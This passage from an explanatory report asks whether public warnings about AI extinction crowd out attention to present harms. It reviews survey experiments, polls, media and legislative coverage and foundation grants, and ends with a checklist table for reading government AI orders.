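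The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which the distraction argument predicts and which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger Study 3 did not reproduce it, but participants in that study rated every statement rather than one of each kind, which may have changed their answers. Calculated from the published figures, the plausible range for the true effect in Study 3 runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely in that sample but a small one is possible.

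#### What the experiments leave open

Public concern about a risk doesn't guarantee that a government will fund or authorize work on it. Participants could rate every risk highly without having to choose between them, while a minister who hires another expert on bioweapons may be unable to hire one on discrimination. Voters could stay just as worried about biased software even as officials reassigned all the staff who worked on it.

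Opinion polls often have the same weakness. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the one-sentence extinction statement in July 2023. The statement puts extinction "alongside" other large risks, and people could agree with it without saying what they would give up. A better experiment would have both officials and members of the public divide a fixed sum among AI risks.

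The experiments also measured only an immediate effect, since participants read five headlines and answered questions in the same survey. The control group read nothing, so a comparison with it can't separate the effect of reading about extinction from the effect of reading anything about AI.

Hoes and Gilardi did not report whether headlines about immediate harms reduce concern about extinction. One reader of Mowshowitz's essay pointed out that their finding on the reverse effect doesn't answer this question. Their data could help answer it, because the group that read about immediate harms also rated existential risks.

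Readers disagree about how much the study shows. Mowshowitz called it "rather definitive", although he conceded that people with limited resources have to choose. Hoes more cautiously told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts the finding about individuals but regards the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. It contrasts the study with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

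### Attention and money beyond the surveys

Newer studies have looked at what journalists and legislators discuss. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news articles focused more than academic papers on tangible social harms and on misinformation. Misuse by malicious actors was the second most common category in the news, but that category can include both fraud and weapons. The comparison doesn't suggest that catastrophe dominates the news, though it can't show whether present harms would have received more coverage if catastrophe had received none.

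American state legislators seem to have paid even less attention to loss of control. *Regulating AI* (2026) examined reports by state committees on AI and found that none discussed AI pursuing its own goals or conflicting with human goals. In a sample of research papers on how people use computers and related subjects, 48% discussed this risk. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the committee reports and 46% of the papers. These shares are only a rough measure of attention, but they show that legislators put present harms on their agendas and left out the risk closest to loss of control.

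There is less evidence about funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the public warnings about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, which raised the yearly amount from about $114,000 to $443,000. This is a single recipient, and the foundation may have planned the second grant before the warnings, but the increase is the opposite of what one would expect if concern about extinction were crowding out funding for work on present harms.

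Some campaigners now think that talking about present harms helps the catastrophic-risk agenda. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when people hear about harms closer to them, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental illness. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups, and concern in a message test may not lead to votes or laws. Still, their result is hard to reconcile with the fear that discussing present harms draws attention away from larger ones.

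### A checklist for a new joint document

A reader can ask the same eight questions about each agenda and compare the answers. A single warning sign proves little, but if most of the signs concern the same agenda, the document probably supports that agenda in words only. The three explanations for neglect can help show why.

Funding clauses need the closest reading, because they can mention money without providing any. Trump's June 2026 order, published by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, gave the White House budget office 30 days to find out whether existing grant programmes had money for AI tools that detect software flaws. Agencies may also lack the staff to carry out an order. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reported critics' fears that the order offered only "performative reassurances" after deep cuts to the government's security teams.

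| Question | Warning sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does anyone have to act on this risk? | It appears in the opening but in few or no duties | Fraud in Biden's order |
| How strong is the verb? | Officials need only "consider" a measure | Checks for bias in lending under Biden's order |
| Did the author use the available legal power? | A duty is voluntary although an earlier government made a similar one compulsory | Reviews of frontier models under Trump's 2026 order |
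| What must exist at the end? | Only a report or guidance | Sexual deepfakes in Biden's order |
| Who pays, and who does the work? | Existing budgets, or a team that has just lost staff | Cybersecurity in Trump's 2026 order |
| If the document leaves the risk to another body, does that body cover it? | The other body gives it little space or money | Bias, which the 2026 International AI Safety Report left out and the UN panel treated briefly |
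| Can outsiders check the work? | The government keeps the results or the rules secret | Company reports under Biden, and Trump's testing framework |
| What happens in the next version? | The subject disappears, or its name acquires a new meaning | "Bias", which came to mean a model's political slant |
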